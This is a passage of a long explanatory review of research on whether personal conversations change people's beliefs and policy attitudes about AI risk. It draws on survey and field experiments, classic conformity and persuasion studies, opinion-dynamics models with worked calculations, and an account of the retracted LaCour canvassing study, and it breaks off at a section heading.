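# Whether personal persuasion changes policy attitudes on AI and other emerging technology risks

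## What it means to persuade someone about a technology risk

Interpersonal persuasion is an attempt by one person to change another's belief or attitude through two-way contact, whether face to face, by telephone or in writing. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) are often told to try it with a parent, a colleague or a member of parliament. The parent might come to think the danger is greater, start to favour a law, or nod and change the subject. The member of parliament might sign a letter without changing her mind. Whether the conversation worked depends on which result the speaker wanted, and asking the listener afterwards is not enough to find out.

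Many of these conversations concern extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Experts disagree about how likely that is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes critics who regard the scenario as speculative and think present harms such as bias and misinformation are more urgent. If a conversation raises a listener's estimate of the risk, that is not evidence that the higher estimate is correct.

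### What a conversation could change

A risk belief is how likely or how severe a person thinks a harm is. Measuring these beliefs requires careful wording. Hoes and Gilardi first asked respondents what AI "will cause or be capable of causing", then realised that the question might combine likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in later studies.

A policy attitude is how far a person favours or opposes a particular government action, such as binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. It need not follow from her belief about the risk. Someone can think AI may well end in disaster and still oppose such rules because she expects companies to evade them or a rival country to ignore them. Issue importance is how much a person cares about the matter relative to her other concerns. Position-taking is a lawmaker's public act of support, such as a signature, cosponsorship,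 post or recorded vote, as opposed to a private view. Action means steps such as calling a representative, giving money or voting differently.

An experiment on AI and jobs changed people's beliefs about a risk without changing their policy attitudes. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 2,440 US adults either to a control group or to read that experts expected "transformative AI" to take over many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment. Support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and job retraining did not change. Earlier dates did not generally produce more worry. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because readers found it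 the most credible.

That result fits a more general finding about political opinions. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments on members of the public and political elites to test whether changing one opinion changes related ones. Even among people whose views were already consistent, changing one attitude did not necessarily change related attitudes. A speaker who convinces a listener of the danger therefore cannot assume that the listener also supports a remedy.

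Persuasion sometimes changes policy attitudes. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with a generative AI system on personalised what-if stories that made a distant policy risk feel close. Their policy attitudes on satellite cybersecurity shifted by 0.54 standard deviations more than those of people who read an ordinary vignette, and by 0.67 more than those of a placebo group. These are large shifts relative to the usual spread of people's answers, which is what a standard deviation measures. On science funding, the differences were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was not statistically significant. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the preceding two years, which may explain part of the gap, because people have less settled views on subjects they have barely heard of. AI falls between the two cases because it is heavily covered in the news, but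 few people have encountered any particular proposal for regulating it.

The importance people give an issue can lag behind their beliefs and attitudes about it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from spring 2026, describes American sentiment towards AI as broadly negative but places AI outside the public's twenty most important issues. That ranking comes from a survey that was already some months old, in which AI was rising faster than any other issue.

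The gap between attitude and action is even wider. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and showed some of them a fictitious political statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign one of three petitions on the subject, but around 3% signed when the survey gave them a link to the real petition. Similarly, in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), firms that received information about how far software could automate white-collar work updated their expectations but did not change their hiring and firing plans.

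### Persuasion and things that resemble it

Suppose a colleague says after a conversation at lunch that she now supports binding rules on AI. In the ordinary sense of the word, she was persuaded only if she weighed what she heard and her own view changed.

She may have conformed, agreeing because everyone else at the table did and disagreeing would have been awkward. In an anonymous survey that evening, she would give the same answer as the day before. Or she may have taken a cue, adopting the position because a person or party she trusts holds it, without examining the arguments. Her attitude has then changed, but it may change back if that person or party changes position.

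Mobilising is different again. If she already favoured the rules and the lunch got her to write to her representative, it changed her behaviour but not her attitude. Campaigns often care more about mobilising people than about converting them, and a message that does one well may do the other poorly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of AI-risk messages on 1,063 respondents, in which risks to jobs and to children had the highest potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the lowest in every demographic group. Because that ranking is about mobilising, it does not settle which message would change a sceptic's mind.

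Manipulation changes an attitude by bypassing the listener's judgement, for instance with invented facts, a concealed interest or a false deadline. Manipulation and honest argument both appear in survey data as a higher number on the same scale, so a measured change in attitude does not show whether the speaker was right or treated the listener fairly.

### The argument for talking to people

People who advise talking to others about AI risk usually make a single claim, that enough conversations will lead to better policy. This claim depends on five premises.

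1. Contact with another person changes attitudes.
2. The change lasts.
3. It holds for unfamiliar technologies, and not only for issues that people have argued over for decades.
4. It reaches people with power over policy.
5. It alters what those people do.

Evidence for one premise is seldom evidence for the next. A doorstep experiment with a second survey three months later provides evidence on the first two premises but not the other three. A poll showing that opinion on AI shifts easily may support the third premise while casting doubt on the second, because an opinion that changes after one short text can change back after another.

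Whether the premises hold also depends on whom someone tries to persuade. A constituent who talks to her own member of parliament satisfies the fourth premise immediately, but the first must now hold for a professional politician with staff, a party and little time, and experiments on ordinary voters are weak evidence of that. A lawmaker may also act without any change of attitude, for example by signing a statement because forty constituents wrote to her.

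### How researchers measure influence

Measuring a conversation's effect requires knowing what the listener would think now if it had never happened, which nobody can observe. Comparing people who had such conversations with people who did not is a poor substitute, because people who discuss AI risk with friends tend to have friends who already share their interests (sociologists call this homophily). The friends may therefore have agreed before they talked.

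To measure the effect of contacting people, researchers randomly choose whom to contact from a list, then later survey both those they contacted and those they didn't. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the contact.

A complication follows at once, because many people do not open the door or pick up the telephone. Say that campaigners approach 100 people, 30 of them talk, and those 30 move by 5 points on average on a 0–100 scale of support for some rule. The 30 have moved by 150 points between them. Spread over everyone approached, that is

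effect per person approached = 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points.

Researchers call this the intent-to-treat effect. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) defines it for its own experiments as the average change from assigning a legislator to lobbying, whether or not the lobbying reached the legislator. Dividing the 1.5 points by the share of people who talked gives the 5 points, provided that merely being on the list changed nobody's views. The 1.5 figure is more useful to a campaign with a list of telephone numbers. The 5 is closer for someone whose mother is already willing to talk, though people who will discuss politics with a stranger may be unusually open to begin with. The two figures are almost the same when nearly everyone takes the meeting, as in one of the experiments by Camp and colleagues, where a veterans' advocate met 22 of the 24 state legislators on his list.

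Low contact rates also make effects hard to detect. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) gives an example in which canvassers reach 20% of the people on their list and move them by 5 percentage points, so the average difference between the groups is only 1 point. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 80,000 survey responses. If the canvassers reached everyone, 3,200 would be enough. The required sample is proportional to the inverse square of the contact rate, so a 30% rate would require roughly 36,000. Studies of opinion on AI are usually far smaller. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts were slightly more concerned after short readings, but the data were too weak to show whether the readings had any effect.

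A placebo conversation avoids the problem. Canvassers also knock on the control group's doors, but talk about something unrelated. The researchers then compare only the people who answered the door in each group, which lets them measure the full 5-point effect. *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* describes this design with examples from voter mobilisation. Broockman and colleagues combine it with a survey before the contact, several questions on the same attitude, and online follow-ups that appear unrelated to the visit. In their example, the combination cuts the variable cost of a study from over $1,000,000 to about $20,000.

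Researchers use those follow-ups to measure durability, meaning how much of an effect remains weeks or months later, but for a long time hardly anyone ran more than one. Broockman and colleagues list twelve earlier political experiments in which a placebo was possible. Only one of the twelve surveyed people more than once afterwards, and only two used a placebo. Follow-ups can also mislead because of differential attrition, which occurs when the contact itself affects who answers the later survey. If a talk about AI irritates sceptics so much that they ignore the next questionnaire, the people who remain will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind.

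A simple before-and-after survey lacks most of these protections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one such survey from a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, argued at the event that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. About 180 people came, and 89 responded both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

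Much of the 20-point rise in the median comes from the answer format, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range into the next. The mean rose by 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer twice. There was no control group. The audience was also self-selected, and 93% agreed before the event that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll of US voters. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 have no matching second one, and they may have been less impressed than the rest. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and they add that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel pressure to report one. The second survey came straight after the event and did not ask about any particular law, so it measured belief about risk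 that evening and gives little evidence about policy attitudes or whether the change lasted.

Experimental researchers generally worry that participants will give answers to please them. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* reviews the evidence and concludes that good design normally prevents the problem. The tests in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, with over 12,000 participants, likewise suggest that online survey experiments are fairly robust to it. Anonymous respondents have little reason to flatter a researcher they will never meet, but a father whose son asks whether last night's talk changed his mind is likely to be less candid.

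Asking people how something changed their attitude is a poor way to measure persuasion. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that people often answer this question by giving their current attitude instead of the change. In a 2017 poll on the Alabama Senate race, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Most plausibly, they meant that they supported him anyway. When Graham and Coppock let respondents state their level of support first, the exaggerated reports of change shrank substantially. They recommend asking people for their present view and then for the view they would hold if they had never heard the information. This brings the answers closer to experimental results but does not make them reliable.

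Walker and three co-authors checked such answers against behaviour over time in *Measuring the Effects of Campaign Events*, using a panel that interviewed the same voters before and after Donald Trump's criminal conviction in May 2024. Over 60% of Trump's earlier supporters said the conviction had made them more likely to vote for him. Before the verdict, supporters' answers about how they would vote in either case had implied that a conviction would lower his support by about 10 percentage points. Their actual voting intentions hardly changed.

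## Theories of how people influence one another

An experiment can show that a conversation changed a listener's attitude without showing why. The reason affects whether the change is likely to last. A mother who found her son's argument convincing may keep her new view after he goes home, but if she only wanted to avoid a quarrel, she probably won't. Psychologists, sociologists and mathematicians have proposed several mechanisms since the 1940s, but they developed them using judgments of line length, elections, university examinations and riots, so applying them to a conversation about AI risk requires inference.

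### Being right and being accepted

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two reasons people go along with others. Informational influence leads a person to accept what someone else says as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to conform to someone else's positive expectations, meaning those that create solidarity when met and alienation when not. The two usually occur together, but a person can conform without believing, or accept an opponent's claim as true without wanting to please him.

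The procedure they used came from Solomon Asch, who wanted to know what a person does when everyone around him contradicts what he sees. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) had groups of male students say aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one of the students were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the remaining student spoke. The 123 students who faced a wrong majority got 36.8% of these 12 comparisons wrong, compared with 0.7% for students judging on their own.

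Individuals varied widely, with about 24% never giving in and 27% giving in on eight or more of the twelve rounds. Asch also had 14 students listen to the majority but write down their own answers, and their error rate was 12.5%. On those figures, about two-thirds of the effect came from having to answer aloud. The rest may not have been honest doubt, because all but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers.

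*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reported that students erred 3.6% of the time against a single opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and that larger majorities added little. One ally who gave correct answers cut errors by three quarters. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority reduced the error rate to 9%. If the ally joined the majority halfway through, the student's errors jumped to about the level of someone who had faced a unanimous group all along. They rose less if the ally left for an appointment with the dean. In interviews afterwards, some students who had yielded said they had quickly concluded that the others were right. Some had not wanted to spoil the results, and some had been hiding what they took to be a defect in themselves.

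Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate these motives with 101 students. Some sat face to face with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the other participants' choices. A third set also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters told them that they belonged to one of twenty groups and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Each student faced 24 rounds in which the others were wrong. Students made an average of 7.08 errors face to face, 5.92 behind partitions and 12.47 in the groups competing for tickets. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, the students competing for it made about twice as many errors as those behind partitions without a prize, and seven of the fifteen competing students mentioned, without being asked, that they had felt an obligation to the others.

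The 5.92 errors students made behind partitions are far more than people make when they judge alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that students were also using the other answers as information. This inference is somewhat shaky because many participants had not realised their answers were anonymous, so some of those errors may still have come from social pressure.

People were much harder to influence once they had committed to an answer. Students behind partitions who wrote their own judgement on paper before seeing the others' made 1.37 errors on average, compared with 3.90 for those who wrote it on an erasable pad and wiped it clean after each round. By the same logic, a relative who has already told the family that AI risk is nonsense should be harder to persuade than one who has never said anything about it.

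The line experiments have replicated fairly well, although with smaller effects. Bond and Smith, in *Culture and conformity*, gathered 133 such studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications. In their own version, run in Bern with 202 usable participants, students erred 33% of the time, or 25% when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc.

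Franzen and Mader then had the same groups answer political questions aloud. Among the students, 72% said that trade unions should have more power when the accomplices had said so, compared with 29% when the accomplices had said they should not. The average gap across five questions was 38 percentage points. This is a very large shift, but the students were answering in front of strangers, on general questions that they may rarely have thought about, and were not asked again in private.

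Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, asked participants for their opinions in private. At Pennsylvania State University, 34 students each spent at least half an hour discussing whether the university should have fired its football coach after a child abuse scandal. The two to four others in each discussion were accomplices who took the opposite side. Another 24 students read the same background sheet and a summary of the same arguments. On a secret ballot, 38% of those who had the discussion changed sides, compared with 8% of the readers. Mallinson and Hatemi also coded videos of the discussions and reported that 33% changed both aloud and on the ballot, 10% only aloud and 10% only on the ballot. These figures imply that 43% changed on the ballot, slightly more than the 38% reported.

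The experiment suggests that live discussion can change private opinions even on a subject close to people's identity. However, 16 of the 58 students came from a pilot without random assignment, and without them the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10). The experiment is also weak evidence about why opinions changed, because the accomplices could answer each student's particular objections, which a printed summary cannot do. The difference therefore combines the effects of social pressure and better-aimed argument.

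John Turner, a social psychologist, disputed the distinction in the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that people take a judgement as evidence largely because it comes from someone they regard as a member of their own group. If so, the speaker's identity helps determine what counts as information, and no experiment will cleanly separate the influence of identity from that of information.

The distinction between informational and normative influence matters for a talk about AI risk mainly because it affects how long any change lasts. *Influencing and Conforming*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the standard view that informational influence normally produces private acceptance and lasting change, whereas people yield to normative influence because they want to belong. A lone speaker also exerts little of the pressure that Asch's majorities did. She may do more good as an ally who makes it easier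 for someone already worried to say so among sceptics.

Uncertainty about AI could make people more or less open to personal persuasion. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment yielded more to others' answers when they had to judge the lengths of lines from memory, and hardly anyone can check a claim about future AI systems by direct observation. But Deutsch and Gerard also proposed, without testing it, that people who doubt whether anyone can judge a question will be less open to informational influence. A listener who thinks nobody knows what AI will do has little reason to defer to a relative's view of it.

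### The two-step flow

Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential campaign and noticed how often they mentioned conversations. Some people seemed to advise others. As Katz (2022) recalled in *His Master's Voice*, the suspicion arose that these everyday opinion leaders paid more attention to political messages in the media than the people they influenced did. This led to the theory of the two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to less attentive people.

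The original evidence was thin because it relied on people who described themselves as influential. In 1945 Lazarsfeld's research bureau interviewed more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. The interviewers also tried to trace both women in conversations where one had influenced the other. Elihu Katz joined the project later and wrote it up with Lazarsfeld as *Personal Influence* (1955). Katz's review of this and related studies, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), concluded that they largely supported the hypothesis and considerably refined it.

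Two decades later, Gitlin (1978) reached nearly the opposite verdict in *Media Sociology*, arguing that the Decatur data failed in important ways to confirm the theory and that most later studies contradicted or severely qualified it. He also objected that Katz and Lazarsfeld measured the influence of a broadcast and of a chat with a neighbour on the same scale. He thought this hid broadcasters' power to decide which subjects people discuss at all. Katz and Lazarsfeld had admitted, mostly in footnotes, that they were studying only short-term effects and that the media's longer-term effects might be much greater.

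Researchers who kept the idea loosened it to allow for more than two steps, for talk between equals, and for cases in which people get their news directly from the media but learn from friends how to interpret it. That last version fits AI best, since most people already hear about AI without a friend's help. A speaker can then contribute by saying which of the many stories deserve attention. The theory also implies that a campaigner should look for the person whom others already consult about technology, who may not be prominent in any other way. Gitlin's objection implies that if a talk persuades people after months of alarming headlines, some of the effect is due to the headlines.

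### Thinking it through or going by the speaker

The two-step flow theory describes who talks to whom, but not how listeners process what they hear. The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo addressed this in the 1980s with the elaboration likelihood model. They used "elaboration" to mean thinking carefully about the content of a message. Listeners who are willing and able to elaborate take the central route, where the quality of the arguments determines whether they are persuaded. Listeners who are tired, distracted or indifferent take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or seems likeable. The two routes are ends of a scale, and most conversations fall somewhere between them.

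Their best-known experiment, with Rachel Goldman in 1981, concerned a proposal that all students should pass a comprehensive examination in their final year. Some students heard that the requirement might take effect the following year, when they would have to sit the examination themselves, and others that it was ten years away. The message contained either strong or weak arguments, and the experimenters attributed it either to a high-school class or to a national commission led by a Princeton professor. Students who might face the examination responded mainly to the arguments, while those who would have graduated long before responded mainly to the source.

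In the model, attitudes that people form through careful thought last longer, better withstand counter-arguments and are more likely to affect behaviour. A speaker therefore has reason to make listeners care about the issue before presenting a case. But involved students in the examination experiment were unimpressed by weak arguments even when the source was eminent, so a speaker with weak arguments would do better with a less involved audience.

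In the model, the effect of a source's credibility depends on how much the listener is thinking about the message. A famous computer scientist's name is enough to persuade someone who is barely listening. Someone unsure whether the subject deserves her time may start listening because of the name. Someone who is already thinking hard may treat the scientist's experience as further evidence, or read an ambiguous claim more generously because the scientist made it.

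The effect of a source's credibility can also fade. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on topics such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible, crediting the same article to a trusted source for some students and a distrusted source for others. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later, apparently because students remembered the claim but no longer connected it with the source.

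Critics found the model hard to disprove, because if credibility can act as a cue, prompt thought or serve as an argument, almost any result fits. Petty and Cacioppo also identified strong arguments by testing them on other students and keeping those that drew favourable thoughts, so researchers cannot use the model to predict which arguments about AI will be strong. In 1999 Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson objected that the experiments confounded the type of information with its length, because the cues were usually short and simple and the arguments long. When they presented information about the speaker at length, attentive people used it too. They proposed a single process in which people weigh whatever evidence they have the energy to take in, including evidence about the speaker.

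A relative who sees AI risk as a distant problem is in the same position as the students whose examination was ten years away, so she will probably rely on her opinion of the speaker. Telling her that the danger will come sooner may not change that, since earlier dates did not generally make readers in Menon and Zhang's study more worried. Experiments on conversations with strangers have since directly compared facts, personal stories and attentive listening.

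### Waiting for others

A listener can be fully persuaded and still do nothing because she doesn't want to be the only one. Mark Granovetter, a sociologist, modelled this in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one person would break a window and nobody would follow, although the two crowds are almost identical.

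The result is therefore weak evidence of what people privately think. Granovetter gave another example in which the 100 thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12, no more than about six people act, but if it is slightly higher, nearly everyone does. So a campaign of private conversations might lower dozens of thresholds with no visible result, and then one more conversation might appear to have caused a large number of people to act.

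Granovetter's model is mathematical, and he did not fit it to data. Its main weakness is that nobody can observe a threshold. Researchers who infer thresholds from when people joined can explain any outcome after the fact. People may also join late because they have only just heard about the issue, or because the same news story reached everyone that week. Campaigners who approach lawmakers about AI risk have claimed that recruitment sped up after 40 to 50 supporters. That would fit a threshold model, but also several more ordinary explanations.

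Granovetter's crowd could all see one another, but most people see only those they know. In 2007, Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued that which acquaintances matter depends on what is spreading. A person can learn of a job from a single contact, so such news travels fastest through what they called long ties, links between people who have no friends in common. But many people want to see several others do something costly, risky or embarrassing before they do it themselves, and a long tie usually provides only one example. They showed in simulations that such behaviour can therefore stall in networks full of long ties and spread through tight clusters, where someone's friends also know each other.

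Centola tested the idea in 2010 by placing 1,528 volunteers in artificial online networks and telling them when their assigned contacts joined a health forum. About 54% joined in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones. But registering on a website takes little effort, and the theory is sensitive to its assumptions. Dean Eckles and colleagues showed in 2024 that long ties once again speed up the spread if people very occasionally act after seeing only one example.

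In this model, telling people about AI risk differs from persuading them to act on it, though a speaker may confuse the two. One contact may be enough to tell a cousin in another city that some researchers fear extinction. But an engineer asked to sign a public letter that her employer will dislike may need to see three people from her own team sign first. Signatures from three strangers at three other companies would do little to persuade her.

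### Averaging opinions

Threshold models treat people as either acting or not acting, so mathematicians use averages to model attitudes that change by degrees. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest version in 1974, in which each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and the opinions she hears. DeGroot was asking how a committee of experts might reach a common estimate, and did not claim to describe everyday arguments. In this model, the group ends in complete agreement if people keep talking and everyone's views can reach everyone else, directly or through others.

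Most families do not. Noah Friedkin, a sociologist, and Eugene Johnsen, a mathematician, accounted for lasting disagreement in 1990 by letting people remain attached to where they began:

new opinion = s × (weighted average of the opinions one hears, one's own included) + (1 − s) × starting opinion

The number s, between 0 and 1, is a person's susceptibility to influence. She never changes her opinion if s = 0, and if s = 1 the term for her starting opinion disappears, which leaves DeGroot's formula.

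Take a relative whose support for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems is 20 on a 0–100 scale. The speaker is at 80 and stays there. She gives his opinion a weight of 0.25 and her own 0.75, and her s is 0.4. The weighted average is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35, so after one talk her opinion is

0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 20 = 26.

Before the second talk her own opinion is 26 and her starting opinion is still 20. The same calculation now gives 27.8, and a third talk gives 28.3. The gains shrink towards a limit, which is the opinion x that a further talk would leave unchanged:

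x = 0.4 × (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × x) + 0.6 × 20

Solving this gives x = 20 / 0.7, or about 28.6. However many talks she has, her opinion rises by less than 9 points, and 6 of those come from the first talk. If the talks stop after the first, she hears only her own opinion, which falls from 26 to 22.4, then to about 21, and eventually back to 20.

With s = 1 and the same weights, the first talk moves her to 35, the second moves her to about 46, and enough talks move her to 80. If the speaker also gave her opinion the same weight, they would both end up at 50. Nothing in the model implies that only the listener moves.

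A single survey after a single talk cannot show which model is right. A DeGroot listener who gives the speaker a weight of only 0.10 also moves from 20 to 26. The two cases separate later:

| Opinion on the 0–100 scale | Friedkin–Johnsen, s = 0.4, weight 0.25 | DeGroot, weight 0.25 | DeGroot, weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After one talk | 26 | 35 | 26 |
| After two talks | 27.8 | 46.3 | 31.4 |
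| After three talks | 28.3 | 54.7 | 36.3 |
| After endless talks | 28.6 | 80 | 80 |
| After one talk, then three rounds without any | 20.4 | 35 | 26 |

Telling the models apart would therefore require either repeated talks or repeated surveys after the talks. Gains that shrink rapidly and opinions that drift back to their starting point would favour Friedkin and Johnsen's model, while steady gains and lasting changes in opinion would favour DeGroot's. People's answers vary by more than a point or two from one survey to the next, so a study would need many listeners. The formula also doesn't specify whether a round lasts a day or a month, so a follow-up survey could come too early to detect the drift.

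Suppose instead that the relative has no attachment to her old opinion but lives with a husband who stays at 20, and that she gives the speaker a weight of 0.1, herself 0.3 and her husband 0.6. In DeGroot's model, her opinion follows the same path of 26, 27.8 and 28.3. An investigator who surveys only her therefore cannot tell whether her old opinion or her husband is holding her back. Persuading the husband as well would help separate the two explanations, because she would then drift back only if she were attached to her old opinion.

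Friedkin and Johnsen supported their model with laboratory groups of two to four people, who gave an opinion, discussed the problem, gave a final opinion and reported how much each person had influenced them. With these reports as weights, the model predicted final opinions fairly well. But the weights relied on participants' recollections, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds. The model also doesn't account for the content of arguments. It predicts that final opinions are weighted averages, which can't lie outside the range of the opinions being averaged. Since the 1960s, however, psychologists have repeatedly observed groups whose members already leaned one way become more extreme after discussion than any such average would allow.

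### Where the theories conflict

Several of these disagreements would lead a speaker to do different things.

- Turner puts the speaker's identity first. Petty and Cacioppo let the arguments decide when the listener cares about the subject, and the speaker's standing when she doesn't. In the averaging models one weight covers both. An experiment would have to give the same arguments to different speakers, and different arguments to the same speaker, as the examination study did.
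- A change that comes from careful thought should last, according to Petty and Cacioppo. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model it fades once the talks stop, however the listener arrived at it, unless she was fully susceptible to begin with.
- In DeGroot's model one patient speaker can eventually win by repetition. Asch's results and those of Centola and Macy suggest that three people who each speak once may achieve more than one person who speaks three times.
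- The two-step flow directs a campaigner to well-connected people whom others consult. Centola and Macy's work points towards clusters of people who know each other, at least when the aim is a costly public act.
- The averaging formulas reward exaggeration. If the speaker in the example claimed to be at 100, the first talk would move his relative 8 points instead of 6. Petty and Cacioppo would expect an attentive listener to notice a weak case, and an overstated one may also cost the speaker some of the weight she gives him.
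- In a threshold model a lawmaker signs a statement once enough colleagues have signed. If legislators take cues instead, one trusted colleague may be enough.

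## Conversations with strangers

Researchers have better evidence about conversations between strangers than about any other kind, because political campaigns have voter lists and canvassers and can choose at random whom to visit. Experiments on these conversations test the first two premises, that contact changes attitudes and that the change lasts. They cover election candidates, immigration, transgender rights, British policy questions and conspiracy theories, and not every result carries over to AI.

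### Candidates, ballot measures and party labels

Campaign contact hardly ever changes which candidate people vote for in a general election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies, covering letters, advertisements, phone calls and visits. In the existing experiments, contact in the two months before the election changed a candidate's share of the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. For phone calls and visits alone, including the new studies, the average was 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.50 to 1.66.

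The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran the new studies with Working America, an organisation that canvasses voters door to door. Its canvassers asked people which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it. Poor canvassing does not seem to explain the result. A visit from the same organisation six weeks before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary raised support for its preferred candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week later. Voters were not tired of canvassers, since the vast majority had received no other such visit. Rival campaigns cannot have cancelled out the effect either, because they did not know which voters the researchers had assigned to which group.

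Contact worked better early in a campaign, but its effect faded. The effect of contact more than two months before election day averaged 2.1 points when researchers measured it immediately, although the confidence interval just includes zero. In the few studies with a survey nearer the election, the average was −0.6 points. In Ohio, canvassing in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the effect was gone by election day. Canvassers repeated the programme in the autumn, with no detectable effect on the Senate race.

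Ballot measures, on which people vote directly for or against a proposal, were an exception. Contact changed these votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Just over half of the estimates come from a single study of political mail, which is weak evidence about conversations, but the estimates for campaigns that combined phone calls and visits ranged from 3.0 to 6.3 points. Kalla and Broockman also treat primary elections as an exception. The average effect there was 4.5 points, but the evidence is weaker because the confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4.

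In ballot measures and primaries, the ballot does not show voters which option belongs to their party, so they need some other reason to choose, and a canvasser can supply one. When the ballot does show party labels, voters can choose a candidate without knowing anything else about him. Learning more seldom gives them a reason to switch, because most voters now agree with their party on the issues they have opinions about. By the last weeks of a general election, they have also heard whatever arguments they care to remember from the news.

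A small test in North Carolina in 2016 fits this explanation. Working America's canvassers ended their visits by handing over leaflets about two other contests, a governor's race with party labels and a state supreme court race without them. The leaflets raised support for the organisation's preferred candidate by 0.18 standard deviations in the court race and 0.07 in the governor's race. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

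A person's attitude to binding rules on AI is more like a vote on a ballot measure than a choice between candidates, at least while the parties have not taken clear opposing sides. If they do, people may adopt their party's view, as voters do late in a general election. Early conversations about AI could therefore appear effective but have little lasting effect once the issue becomes partisan.

### The study that never happened

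In late 2014, *Science* published a result that seemed to contradict this pessimism. Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia University, claimed that doorstep conversations could increase support for same-sex marriage, according to WGBH's *An author of paper about changing minds on gay marriage seeks retraction* (2015). Support supposedly rose whether or not the canvasser was gay, but the increase was still present nine months later only if the canvasser was gay, according to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice study says*.

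Broockman and Kalla wanted to try the same kind of canvassing to reduce prejudice against transgender people. They noticed that a surprisingly high 12% of the voters LaCour approached had apparently agreed to take his surveys. LAist reported that in their own pilot, they could not sign up nearly as many people as the roughly 9,500 he claimed. They asked the survey firm that had supposedly collected his data how it had recruited so many people, and the firm replied that it had no record of the project, according to HuffPost.

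Peter Aronow, a political scientist at Yale, joined them in examining the dataset, which allegedly contained repeated answers from the same 11,948 voters to a five-point question about same-sex marriage and a 0–100 "feeling thermometer" for gay men and lesbians (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow 2015). The three found eight statistical irregularities, including results that varied less than real survey answers should. Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* recounts that they showed their report to Green, who confronted LaCour. Green then asked *Science* to retract the article, and it did. LaCour told BuzzFeed News that he stood by the findings (*Data faked in study about gay canvassers*).

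The fraud left open whether canvassing works, because invented data are not evidence either way. The 12% response rate also looks implausible next to Broockman and Kalla's own study, in which 1,825 of the 68,378 registered voters they wrote to, or 2.7%, completed the first survey.

### Ten minutes at the door

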